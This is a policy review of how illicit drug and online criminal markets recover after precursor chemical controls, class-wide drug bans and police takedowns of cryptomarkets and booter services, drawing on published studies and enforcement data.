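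| 2006 rule on sodium permanganate | Cocaine | Price doubled, past-year use down 32% | Little or no recovery after 5–8 years |

Most of these effects lasted longer than the price spikes after air operations in South America, which had relaxation times of two to four and a half months. The last two rows give minimum durations because the studies ended before the measures recovered.

The review by Giommoni and colleagues misstates some durations. It says the methamphetamine effects lasted from four months to two years, although several results in its own evidence lasted longer. It also says hospital admissions were still below their previous level eight years after the 1997 rule, which cannot be right because the study it cites appeared in 2003, six years after the rule.

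They trace the failures to regulators who restricted chemicals that producers were not using, aimed at small producers, or left producers another source.

### When producers have a substitute

US regulators restricted ephedrine one form at a time. The 1989 act covered bulk powder but not tablets. Within a month of the controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, officers seized an illegal laboratory that was using tablets. Sellers of ephedrine tablets had to keep records from 16 April 1994. The DEA advisory *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* describes a "dramatic change" in producers' choice of ingredients shortly afterward.

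Many illegal drug makers turned to pseudoephedrine. The 1996 Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* reports that one family with three shops in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine tablets between August 1994 and June 1995. That was about 100 times as much as manufacturers sold to the region's hospitals and pharmacies. The substitute was therefore on sale in bulk about four months after the rule on ephedrine tablets.

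Regulators took far longer to close the gaps. More than four years passed between the discovery of tablets in a laboratory and the record-keeping rule, and another three between the bulk sales of pseudoephedrine and the October 1997 rule that covered it. That rule exempted blister packs, the sheets that hold each pill in its own pocket. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes each federal law from 1989 to 2000 as pushing producers toward whatever source remained unregulated.

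One laboratory was using tablets within a month of the 1989 controls, but methamphetamine purity did not begin to recover for about three years. Recovery probably took longer because other producers had to hear about the tablets and dealers had to build a trade large enough to replace the powder. On these figures, purity took at least 36 times as long to begin recovering as the first workaround took to appear.

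A substitute may also be worse than the original. Between 2005 and 2008, Mexico limited and then banned ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which yield mostly the more potent of methamphetamine's two mirror-image forms. The main alternative precursor yields an equal mixture of the two unless producers do extra work to separate them. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls* (Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, 2013) tracked the change in US drug samples. The share of samples with unequal mixtures of the two forms rose from about 4 percent before the controls to about 37 percent in 2010. Samples of the most potent type dropped sharply, then partly recovered in the western United States but hardly at all in the center and south.

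Mexico's controls forced producers to sell weaker methamphetamine for several years. But by 2024, the drug was cheaper and more potent in the United States than it had been in the early 1990s, according to Midgette and Reuter (2024).

Giommoni and colleagues think that heroin and cocaine producers have fewer chemical substitutes and cannot move production as easily, which would explain why controls on the chemicals they use tended to have longer effects. The evidence is thin, since only one of the 26 studies covers heroin and three cover cocaine. The 1989 act had only a short effect on cocaine, so a drug's chemistry does not by itself determine how long the effect of a control lasts.

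A before-and-after test can also miss a useful control. Heroin producers need acetic anhydride, which the 1989 act covered in pure form. In 2005 regulators extended the restriction to mixtures containing more than 20 percent of it, and price, purity and seizures did not change, apparently because producers were not using mixtures. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that the rule may have blocked an alternative source before producers needed it. If so, the rule worked as intended, even though it is counted among the 23 failures.

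### Pharmacies and imports

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products behind the counter or locked up. Most also required identification. Because the states acted on different dates, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare states that had acted with those that had not. This *difference-in-differences* design is stronger than a single national series because a nationwide event would affect both groups of states.

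Dobkin and colleagues estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent. The smallest laboratories closed most often, so production within the United States fell by less, about 25 percent. But the researchers found no evidence of a change in the quality-adjusted price, in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients, or in drug arrests, so the laws do not appear to have made the drug scarcer. They point out that closing the laboratories is still a benefit, because laboratories leave toxic waste in homes and motel rooms.

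The likely reason is imports, which acted as a fallback, like the land route in SOAR. In *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, Freylejer and Orr (2023) combined data on laboratory seizures and prices in a model of illegal production. They estimated that the state and federal controls of those years raised domestic producers' costs by 114 to 190 percent, but that a shift to Mexican methamphetamine reduced the effect on prices by 62 to 83 percent. The imported share rose from about 60 percent to between 75 and 85 percent in the areas closest to the border, and from 40 percent to between 60 and 75 percent in those farthest away. Prices rose by 30 to 35 percent near the border and by 40 to 55 percent far from it.

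The studies disagree about how much prices rose. Dobkin and colleagues found no detectable increase, while D'Este found a short-term spike. Street prices are noisy enough to hide a moderate rise, and Freylejer and Orr's figures depend on their model of how producers behave. Even their highest estimate is less than half the smallest estimated rise in domestic costs, so the main conclusion does not depend on which study is right.

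The successful rules of the 1990s reached bigger producers. *Impact of US and Canadian precursor regulation on methamphetamine purity* (Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan, 2009) examined federal restrictions on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in the forms large-scale producers used. Large producers do not buy their ingredients at pharmacies, so a purchase limit of a few grams does not affect them. That would explain why Mississippi's prescription rule cut laboratory seizures but left the price unchanged.

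Foreign supply undercut controls in other countries too. The Czech Republic tightened its pharmacy rules in 2009, when small-scale producers dominated the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no resulting change in arrests or nonfatal poisonings, but organized crime groups and foreign nationals became more involved. They obtained the chemicals from neighboring countries with looser rules. The Czech rules may therefore have replaced small-scale producers with suppliers who are harder to stop.

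### Did the sodium permanganate rule last?

Cocaine producers traditionally used potassium permanganate, which the 1989 act restricted. US production and exports of sodium permanganate, a direct substitute, surged in the early 2000s. DEA's *Control of Sodium Permanganate as a List II Chemical* (2006) extended controls to the substitute by requiring distributors to register and keep records of large sales.

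Cunningham's team found that after the rule took effect in December 2006, the US price of cocaine doubled, its purity fell by 35 percent, and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32 percent. These changes had reversed little or not at all when the data ended five to eight years later. The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins said that, if correct, the work was the "most significant drug policy paper of this century."

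The speed of the effect is one reason to doubt it. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street, yet the team's model places the effect at the date of the rule. The team replies that producers had no stockpiles of the chemical, so they ran short at once and dealers adjusted. Giommoni finds that plausible for methamphetamine, which has a shorter supply chain, but much less so for cocaine. The earlier studies of South American air operations estimated delays of four to six months, even though those operations stopped cocaine ingredients directly. Producers also had time to build stockpiles, because the DEA published its proposal on 1 March 2005, 21 months before the rule took effect.

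Colombia also changed its strategy at about the same time. Juan Manuel Santos became defense minister in July 2006 and shifted effort from destroying coca crops to disrupting cocaine production and transport. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures rose by 60 percent and laboratory closures by 26 percent. Using marijuana or heroin as a control cannot separate the effects of this campaign from those of the chemical rule, because the campaign and the rule both affected cocaine in particular.

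Midgette and Reuter instead attribute the decline in cocaine use to weaker demand, perhaps because methamphetamine had become cheaper, and note that cocaine production in the Andes has expanded substantially over the last decade. Weaker demand would normally lower the price, so it cannot explain why the price doubled after 2006, but it could explain why use stayed low later. If production has expanded, producers must by now have found enough permanganate or a substitute. The rule may therefore have caused a shortage for some years, while other changes kept use from recovering afterward.

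Other countries also get their cocaine from South America, so if the rule caused a shortage at the source, their prices and purity should have changed at about the same time. Checking this would be a good test, and Giommoni and colleagues recommend that researchers do it.

### Simultaneous events and a single team

Twelve of the 26 studies in the review come from Cunningham's team, including the only one on heroin and two of the three on cocaine. Agreement among these studies shows that the team applied its method consistently, but it is weak evidence that the method is sound or that the DEA data used in several of them are accurate.

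When the team published its first study, on hospital admissions, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) raised the problem in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* that other events had coincided with the controls. In August 1989, three months before the first chemical controls, Colombian traffickers assassinated the leading presidential candidate. The Colombian and US governments responded with a campaign against cocaine, and US drug arrests and seizures rose to record levels. Emergency-room reports involving methamphetamine fell by 40 percent in the following year, but those involving other drugs also fell, by 25 percent, and even marijuana reports fell by about a third.

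If methamphetamine reports would have fallen by the same 25 percent without the law, then the law itself reduced them by about 20 percent (0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80), half the apparent reduction. The same adjustment slightly raises the estimated reductions for 1995 and 1997, to about 35 percent each, because reports for other drugs rose a little in those years.

Other indicators were less consistent. Among men arrested in San Diego, the share testing positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 percent in 1994 to 29 percent in 1996. But after the 1997 rule, the share fell in only one of the five cities where use was highest. A White House price series showed no increase in 1995, though Dobkin and Nicosia found that the price tripled that year. Quarterly national averages would blur a four-month spike centered on California, but its complete absence is surprising.

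Cunningham's team answered some of this by adding control series to later studies. Methamphetamine arrests in California fell by 44 percent after the 1989 act, while marijuana arrests did not fall. Heroin and cocaine arrests also fell, which would be expected if restrictions on their chemicals worked too, but the crackdown on cocaine could have produced part of this pattern. Dobkin and Nicosia independently support the team's findings on the 1995 shortage, and Giommoni considers the methamphetamine results from the 1990s convincing.

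Giommoni is less satisfied with the Canadian and Mexican results. Two Canadian rules in 2003 preceded increases in US methamphetamine purity of 16 and 14 percentage points, and a third in January 2004 preceded a fall of 14 points. The team suggests that larger and more capable producers displaced small ones, but other research indicates that the number of Canadian sellers, importers and exporters was growing. For Mexico, two of the team's papers date the intervention to November 2005, when the government began to limit imports. A third paper adds an earlier intervention in January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to strengthen its controls. The January date coincides with an abrupt change in the drug samples. Giommoni sees no proof of manipulation, but he recommends that researchers register their intervention dates and methods before they look at the data.

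None of the 26 studies examines in depth how strictly anyone enforced the rules. A long-lasting effect could therefore mean that a chemical was hard to replace, or that inspectors kept checking.

### Height, duration and cost

Reuter and Caulkins also objected that Cunningham's first study measured the initial drop in admissions rather than the total number prevented. A 50 percent drop that fades steadily to nothing over 18 months prevents four and a half months' worth of admissions, while a 30 percent drop that holds for seven years prevents about 25 months' worth.

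The burden of a control can outlast its benefits. In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Blemings and Cunningham (2024) judge that the controls were probably cost-effective at first. Illegal producers later adjusted their supply, but people with colds still had to follow the rules. (Scott Cunningham, the co-author here, is not the Cunningham who led the twelve studies.)

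The review covers interventions only up to 2010 and includes no studies of fentanyl. Since then, methamphetamine production has become harder to observe. UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* reports that global methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024, while reported seizures of its precursors fell by 85 percent. Authorities also dismantled 94 percent fewer laboratories. Producers had moved to larger sites and to countries with weaker controls, but the number of dismantled laboratories also fell partly because officials now count fewer kinds of site as a laboratory.

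## Banned molecules and their replacements

A methamphetamine producer who loses an ingredient must find another way to make the same drug. Producers of newer synthetic drugs can also switch to a different drug that the law does not yet cover. Forensic laboratories can date these switches because they identify the molecules in seized powders, used syringes and the blood of people who have died. Early-warning systems collect the first reports of each new substance. These records give more reliable dates than histories of smuggling, although a laboratory usually finds only what it tests for.

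### Lists and classes

The simplest way to ban drugs is to list them. A list covers only the molecules it names, so a producer can change a small part of a banned molecule and sell a legal product with much the same effect. Officials must then identify the new drug, gather evidence of harm and add it to the list, while the producer prepares the next drug.

A *class-wide* (or generic) ban describes a core structure and covers the drugs built on it, including drugs nobody has made yet. A chemist can no longer get around the ban with a small change and has to find a different core that still works. An AI classifier that blocks a whole topic, rather than particular prompts, relies on the same idea. Britain went further in May 2016 and banned the supply of any psychoactive substance that the law did not exempt, whatever its structure.

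In *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026) compared British, Chinese and United Nations (UN) controls on these substances. They counted the drugs that toxicologists found after deaths in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 2007 to 2022. Chinese controls matter to Britain because China has been a main source of these drugs.

### Synthetic cannabinoids before and after 2021

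Synthetic cannabinoids imitate the main active ingredient of cannabis and are often much stronger. Until 2021 China banned them individually, by name. The table shows how often toxicologists found each of six of these drugs in the deaths that Rock and colleagues studied.

| Drug | China's control | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5F-ADB | 2018, by name | 37 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
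| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 2021, as a class | 0 | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 4F-MDMB-BINACA | 2021, as a class | 0 | 3 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 2021, as a class | 0 | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| 4F-MDMB-BICA | 2021, as a class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 22 | 2 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 2021, as a class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| All synthetic cannabinoids | – | 69 | 87 | 63 | 89 | 112 | 14 |

Detections of 5F-ADB fell by 90 percent in the year after China listed it. Total detections fell by only 28 percent, because three other drugs spread in 2019. By 2020 the total had passed its 2018 level. By that measure, the market took about two years to recover. At least one replacement existed before the ban. According to *New Psychoactive Substances Intoxications and Fatalities during the COVID-19 Epidemic*, MDMB-4en-PINACA had been available since 2017, but seizures of it increased in 2020, after two similar drugs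 came under international control.

Britain's 2016 law already covered these replacements, yet total detections were higher in 2021 than in any earlier year. The law ended open sales in shops but did not apply to factories in China. Rock and colleagues found a similar pattern for opioids and stimulants. British controls usually came first, but detections tended to fall only after China imposed its own. But four relatives of fentanyl that China controlled in 2015 were most common in 2017, and some stimulants had declined years before China banned them.

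On 11 May 2021, China announced that it would ban synthetic cannabinoids as a class (Medical Xpress, *China issues total ban on synthetic cannabinoids*, 2021). The ban took effect on 1 July and covered seven core structures. Detections in the British data fell from 112 in 2021 to 14 in 2022. Detections of ordinary cannabis hardly changed (511 and 512), so slow reporting of deaths does not explain the drop. Part of the drop could be because laboratories were not yet testing for the newest drugs.

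Replacements appeared quickly. *Identification of AD-18, 5F-MDA-19, and pentyl MDA-19 in seized materials* (2021), published online five months after the ban took effect, describes three types of cannabinoid that fell outside China's definitions. Two of the three drugs in its title belong to a new family that chemists call OXIZIDs. The *2022 Q1 Synthetic Cannabinoids Trend Report* (2022) from the Center for Forensic Science Research and Education (CFSRE), a US laboratory that tracks new drugs, shows a marked shift away from the main banned families by early 2022. *Identification of urinary biomarkers* (Chang, Fong and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Singapore, older cannabinoids declined notably before OXIZIDs surfaced.

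But the replacements do not seem to have restored the old market in Britain. Only three of the 14 detections in 2022 were of drugs the Chinese ban did not cover. Instead, some of the banned drugs came back. *Waxy‐ or Putty‐Like Materials as a Novel Drug Preparation* reports them in Scottish prisons between January and October 2023, alongside an ingredient not covered by the ban. A hair-testing study from October 2026, *Development and Validation of a UPLC-MS/MS Method*, also found mostly older cannabinoids, with OXIZIDs in only a few samples.

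### Fentanyl's ingredients

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 50 times as potent as heroin. After an outbreak that killed at least 972 people, the United States restricted one of its precursors, NPP, in 2007. Deaths fell, and reports of fentanyl began to climb again only in 2012. The US government's *Supplemental Information for Nine Fentanyl and Fentanyl Analogue Precursors* (2021) links the fall to the restriction. If the restriction was the cause, the five years before reports rose again would be one of the longest lags in the drug record. But outbreaks can end for other reasons, and there was no control series to rule them out.

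NPP and a second precursor, ANPP, came under international control only in 2017. China's restrictions took effect on 1 February 2018, according to DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls On Two Fentanyl Precursor Chemicals*. Producers moved to three other precursors: 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl. It is unclear exactly when producers first used them, but they were common by 2020, when DEA chemists traced 66 percent of 689 seized samples to a method that starts from 4-AP. That method therefore became dominant within about three years of both controls. Without a comparable figure from before 2017, it is uncertain how much of that 66 percent was new.

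Governments took longer to respond. The United States restricted 4-AP in May 2020. The UN agreed to control it and 1-boc-4-AP in March 2022, and added norfentanyl that year. China did not restrict the three chemicals until 1 September 2024, according to Exovera's *China Imposes Controls on Three Fentanyl Precursors* (2024). Its rules required reports, permits and licenses but did not ban production.

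By then producers had switched chemicals again. In 2020, US laboratories began to find a variant of the newly restricted precursors that the US rule did not cover. DEA's *Designation of Halides of 4-Anilinopiperidine as List I Chemicals* (2023) counts laboratory reports of the related fentanyl *analogs* (close chemical relatives of fentanyl). These reports fell from 2,960 in 2018 to 743 in 2020, then rose to 19,831 in 2021. The workaround took about a year to spread, while the DEA took more than three years to restrict the variant, in a rule published in October 2023.

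The DEA attributes the jump to producers evading precursor controls. That is plausible, but such analogs were fairly common in 2017 and 2018, before the United States restricted 4-AP. Most producers also kept making ordinary fentanyl, which laboratories reported 156,629 times in 2021, up from 124,773 in 2020.

In 2024 the UN added two more precursors, 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone. It is unclear when producers began to rely on either one, so the two years between the 2022 and 2024 controls show only how fast the UN acted. Control did make the trade easier to monitor. *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026) reports that authorities used advance notices of chemical exports to stop three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, enough to make up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of fentanyl.

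### From fentanyl analogs to nitazenes

China at first listed fentanyl analogs by name. For example, it banned carfentanil from 1 March 2017, and detections in British deaths fell from 51 that year to none in 2018. The United States controlled fentanyl-related drugs as a class in 2018, and China did the same on 1 May 2019.

China's class-wide ban nearly ended direct shipments of fentanyl to the United States. In 2016 and 2017, 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl that officers seized from shipments to the United States came from China. By March 2025, the State Department was reporting almost none coming directly from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). But Chinese traders switched to selling unregulated precursors. Producers in Mexico made these into fentanyl, so they did not need a new molecule.

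New molecules also appeared, including nitazenes, a family of opioids that a Swiss company first made in the 1950s while looking for painkillers. *Nitazenes*, a review of the family, reports only isolated cases before 2019, including ten deaths in Moscow in 1998. In 2019, one nitazene, isotonitazene, appeared in Europe and North America. The Colombo Plan, an intergovernmental organization, describes nitazenes as an immediate response to China's ban.

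If so, nitazenes took years to become common in Europe. Ten countries detected more than 50,000 tablets containing them in 2024, compared with 380 in 2022, according to the European Union Drugs Agency's *European Drug Report 2026*. Reuters reports 195 deaths tied to nitazenes in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times the number in 2023.

The long delay makes it hard to say what caused the growth. Rock and colleagues mention restrictions on fentanyl analogs and a shortage of heroin from Afghanistan, where the Taliban banned opium growing in 2022. The motive for producing nitazenes is unclear, according to *Naloxone Use in Novel Potent Opioid and Fentanyl Overdoses*, a study of emergency patients.

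### From nitazenes to orphines

China banned nitazenes as a class on 1 July 2025. Their main replacements belong to another family, the orphines. Of all recent substitutes, the orphine cychlorphine has the best-dated record. EUDA's *Cychlorphine* (2026) reports that the drug may have been on the European market by June 2024, about 13 months before the ban, which would make the lag from ban to first workaround negative.

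Cychlorphine became common only after the ban. European seizures rose from 18 in 2024 to 142 in 2025, with another 68 in the first three months of 2026. In Latvia, chemists found it in 6 percent of used syringes collected in November and December 2024, and in 56 percent a year later. Four countries reported 31 deaths with confirmed exposure. One occurred in August 2024 and the other 30 from August 2025 onward, starting a month after the ban.

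Estonia and Latvia made 215 of the 228 seizures, so cychlorphine had not spread widely across Europe. Some laboratories do not routinely test for it, and EUDA's call for faster reporting in March 2025 may have raised the counts. But CFSRE (2026) found a similar shift in North America, where nitazenes declined in its toxicology cases after July 2025 while orphines increased, mostly because of cychlorphine.

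The early-warning system worked, but legal controls were slow to follow. Swedish police seized cychlorphine in August 2024, and Sweden restricted it that December. By May 2026, only 11 of the 27 EU members had restricted it, and the World Health Organization had not started the assessment that normally precedes UN control. Brorphine, the first orphine to spread, came under UN control in 2022, three years after it was first reported. A class-wide ban avoids this delay for drugs within the class, but lawmakers must start again when producers move to another family. China banned nitazenes as a class six years after isotonitazene was first reported.

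### Drugs that would have appeared anyway

New drugs keep appearing whether or not anyone bans the old ones. By the end of 2021, early-warning systems worldwide had recorded 1,124 new psychoactive substances, according to *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level*, a study of Germany's drug law. Most never need a ban because they soon disappear. *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits* reports that about 87 have been placed under international control since 2014.

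A new opioid that appears soon after a ban is weak evidence that the ban caused it. Europe recorded seven new synthetic opioids in 2025, according to EUDA's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market* (2026). If new opioids appear at random at that rate, there is about a 69 percent chance (1 − e^(−7/6)) that at least one will appear in any two-month period.

A sharp rise in an existing drug just as the banned one declines is better evidence. Cychlorphine fits that description, though TalkingDrugs' *Orphines* suggests that falling heroin supplies may have contributed to its rise. The evidence on OXIZIDs is less clear. Hair samples collected from New York nightclub-goers in June 2021, after China had announced its ban but before it took effect, showed exposure to one of them. Producers may have been preparing for the ban or trying out new drugs as usual.

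The evidence that controls on brorphine led to other orphines is weak. CFSRE (2026), in a bulletin with the Colombo Plan, suggests that the controls accelerated the development of new variants, but the variants appeared about four years later. The nitazene ban did not lead to most of them either, since three of the five later orphines listed in *Increase in Fatal Overdoses Linked to Novel Synthetic Opioid N-Propionitrile Chlorphine (Cychlorphine)* (Krotulski, Papsun and colleagues, 2026) had already been documented in 2024.

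### Did class-wide bans buy time?

| Control | Replacement | First recorded | Became common |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN controls two fentanyl precursors, 2017 | Three other precursors | No firm date | By 2020 |
| China lists 5F-ADB, 2018 | Similar cannabinoids | 2017–2018 | 2019 |
| United States restricts 4-AP, May 2020 | Variants of the precursor | 2020 | 2021 |
| China bans the fentanyl class, May 2019 | Nitazenes | 2019 as a street drug | 2023–2024 in Europe |
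| China bans the main cannabinoid families, July 2021 | OXIZIDs | By June 2021 | Early 2022 in some places, still rare in others |
| China bans the nitazene class, July 2025 | Orphines | 2019; cychlorphine by June 2024 | Late 2025 in Latvia and Estonia |

The cannabinoid record is the best evidence that class-wide bans delay the market's recovery. After China listed 5F-ADB, total detections in Britain recovered in two years. After the class-wide ban, they fell by 88 percent, and the most obvious replacements stayed rare. However, the British series ends in 2022, too early to show whether the market later recovered.

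Orphines are the main evidence against the idea that replacement takes longer when the next drug must come from a different chemical family. Cychlorphine, an orphine, replaced nitazenes in parts of the Baltic within about five months, faster than the replacement of some drugs that governments had banned by name. Pharmaceutical companies had explored related drugs in the 1960s and 1970s, so chemists did not have to discover a new family. The lag after a class-wide ban seems to depend less on how different the next family is than on whether somebody is already selling a good substitute from it. When somebody is, defenders can sometimes anticipate the switch. EUDA warned in *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* that China's control of nitazenes might redirect the market, and named cychlorphine among the orphines to watch.

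### Were the replacements more dangerous?

Some replacements were more potent than fentanyl. *Behavioural Effects and Naloxone Effectiveness With New Synthetic Opioids* reports that isotonitazene was about three times as potent in tests on rodents. CFSRE puts cychlorphine at about ten times fentanyl's potency in laboratory tests on cells or tissue. But brorphine was about as potent as fentanyl or slightly less so, according to CFSRE's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats*.

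Shifting to a distant chemical family can also defeat the tools that protect users. Many people check their drugs with paper test strips, but UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026) warns that strips for fentanyl or nitazenes do not detect orphines. Doctors and toxicologists also know less about the new drugs. *Pharmacological evaluation of new generation OXIZID synthetic cannabinoid receptor agonists* (2024) argues that class-wide bans have encouraged producers to adopt structures for which there is little pharmacological data.

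A more potent drug does not necessarily cause more deaths if fewer people take it. Synthetic cannabinoids were found in far fewer British deaths after the 2021 ban, however potent the replacements were.

Rock and colleagues suggest that bans can also push users back to older and deadlier drugs, noting that cocaine detections rose sharply after Britain's 2016 law removed many new stimulants from open sale. But the law did not clearly change the trend. Detections had already more than doubled, from 236 in 2011 to 502 in 2015, and they grew by 26 percent in 2015, 19 percent in 2016 and 27 percent in 2017.

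## Measured recovery after takedowns of online criminal services

Researchers can measure the recovery of online criminal services in days or even hours, because these services have to stay visible to their customers. Laboratories can usually date a new drug's appearance only to the month or year.

The main studies cover two kinds of service. *Cryptomarkets* are websites where independent dealers sell drugs and other illegal goods. Dealers and buyers connect through Tor, software that hides their location, and buyers pay in bitcoin. *Booters* sell denial-of-service attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. These attacks flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. Customers need little technical skill, and many attack their opponents in online games.

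### What researchers count

Researchers track a cryptomarket with software that regularly copies its listings and dealer profiles. Most buyers leave a rating after each purchase, so the number of new ratings is a rough measure of sales. When dealers move to another market, researchers recognize them by their usernames and PGP keys, the encryption keys that dealers use to prove who they are. Bitcoin's public ledger provides a separate record of payments.

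Researchers measure booter attacks mainly with *honeypots*, decoy computers that look useful to attackers. Many booters send small requests to badly configured computers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so that much larger replies go to the victim. When a booter tries to use a honeypot this way, researchers learn whom it is attacking. They also record the running totals of attacks that most booters advertise. After a seizure, police can redirect the booter's web address to a page that counts visitors.

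These records have gaps. A dealer who starts again with a new name and key looks like one dealer leaving and another arriving. Honeypots detect only some kinds of attack. *Booting the Booters* (2019) found that after a large takedown in December 2018 the growth in honeypot counts flattened, while booters' own totals kept rising from the following March. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, who wrote the paper, believe that booters had begun to attack directly from hijacked computers. The honeypot counts alone would therefore have made the takedown look more effective than it was.

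### Drug markets after Operation Onymous

In Operation Onymous, launched on 5 November 2014, police from 17 countries arrested 17 people and closed several cryptomarkets, including three of the largest. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) tracked those three markets and two large ones that survived, Agora and Evolution, from January 2014 to March 2015.

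Sales fell for about nine weeks, then rebounded in the first week of 2015 and soon far exceeded their old level. They also fell on Agora and Evolution, which were still open, so the operation scared people using those markets. Prices hardly changed. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni write that the number of active dealers almost recovered within a month, but the weekly counts in their study came close to the October peak only at the end, about four months after the operation.

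Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, just 6 percent could be found selling on the two surviving markets after four weeks, and 8 percent after 12. Some may have returned under new names, but probably not many, because new registrations on both markets fell in those weeks. Others may have moved to smaller markets, gone back to selling offline, or quit. Sales recovered even though few of these dealers returned under their old names.

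Décary-Hétu and Giommoni could not run formal statistical tests because their copies of the markets were too irregular. A larger study, *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, ran such tests on almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets. It estimated a loss of 627 dealers after Onymous and 910 after Evolution closed.

Recovery is usually faster than it was after Onymous. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) traced bitcoin payments around 24 closures and found that total trading volume recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85 percent of the number expected without the closure. About two-thirds of the users who moved chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade.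 The typical user who moved had traded ten times as much as the typical user who did not.

Part of the difference between nine days and nine weeks may come from how recovery was measured. ElBahrawy and colleagues compared short-term and long-term averages, a technique from financial trading that may register a recovery when volume starts to rise, before it returns to its old level. Onymous also closed several markets at once, which probably made it harder for users to agree on where to go next.

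### The market that police ran

In 2017, police took advantage of this habit of moving together. The Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, a smaller drug market, and kept it open. In early July the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing it. Many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, where the police had switched off the encryption of private messages. Over 27 days, the police monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses, according to *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), a report from IDPC, a network of drug policy organizations. On 20 July the police closed Hansa and revealed the plan, named Operation Bayonet.

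*Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) studied how dealers reacted by examining all 220 who joined the forum of Dream Market, the new market leader, in July and August. About 50 percent had previously sold only on AlphaBay, 2 percent only on Hansa and 8 percent on both. (The paper's text gives 40 percent for AlphaBay, but only 50 percent fits its count of 131 dealers with a history on either market.) The other 40 percent had no recorded past. About a third of the 131 had changed their username, their key or both. After the Hansa announcement, dealers with no recorded past kept arriving, while the number traceable to Hansa stopped growing.

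The researchers took this as a sign that established dealers were abandoning their reputations because they no longer knew what the police had learned about them. A handful did try, and were identified because they reused an old e-mail address. But Hansa had been a minor market before July, so few of its dealers would have turned up at Dream Market anyway. There is also no figure for how many new dealers have no earlier history in an ordinary month. The number of users on Dream Market's forum nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2017, to almost 20,000, which indicates that many people still trusted cryptomarkets enough to use them.

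Later police operations have not ended the trade either. In June 2025, European police closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than half a million active users and 17,000 listings, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*.

### Booters and the kinds of police action

Data on booters let us compare different kinds of action against the same trade. Collier and colleagues modeled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and for school holidays, when attacks rise. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction and matched each to an event.

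| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Court sentences a creator of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
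| Court sentences a man linked to the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |

Matching events to drops after the fact can produce coincidental matches. Collier and colleagues give the court cases little weight because the effects varied widely between countries and other events overlapped with the Mirai sentence. According to Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's summary of the research, the effect of arrests lasted about two weeks.

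The two longest effects followed actions that made it hard to find any working booter. Customers had used the forum to find and compare booters, and the December 2018 operation removed two of the three leading services. When police closed only Webstresser, its customers could go elsewhere. Recorded attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for several weeks, which Collier and colleagues attribute to revenge on the Dutch police.

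An advertising campaign cost less and had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for seven or eight months, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the warnings mainly put off new customers, many of whom believed booters were legal. Growth in attacks on British targets resumed a few months after the campaign ended.

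Customers can also be slow to adopt a readily available workaround. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

### Seizing the same sites twice

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on repeated takedowns. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 never returned. On 5 May 2023 US authorities seized 11 booters, including nine that had returned after the first seizure. All 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours.

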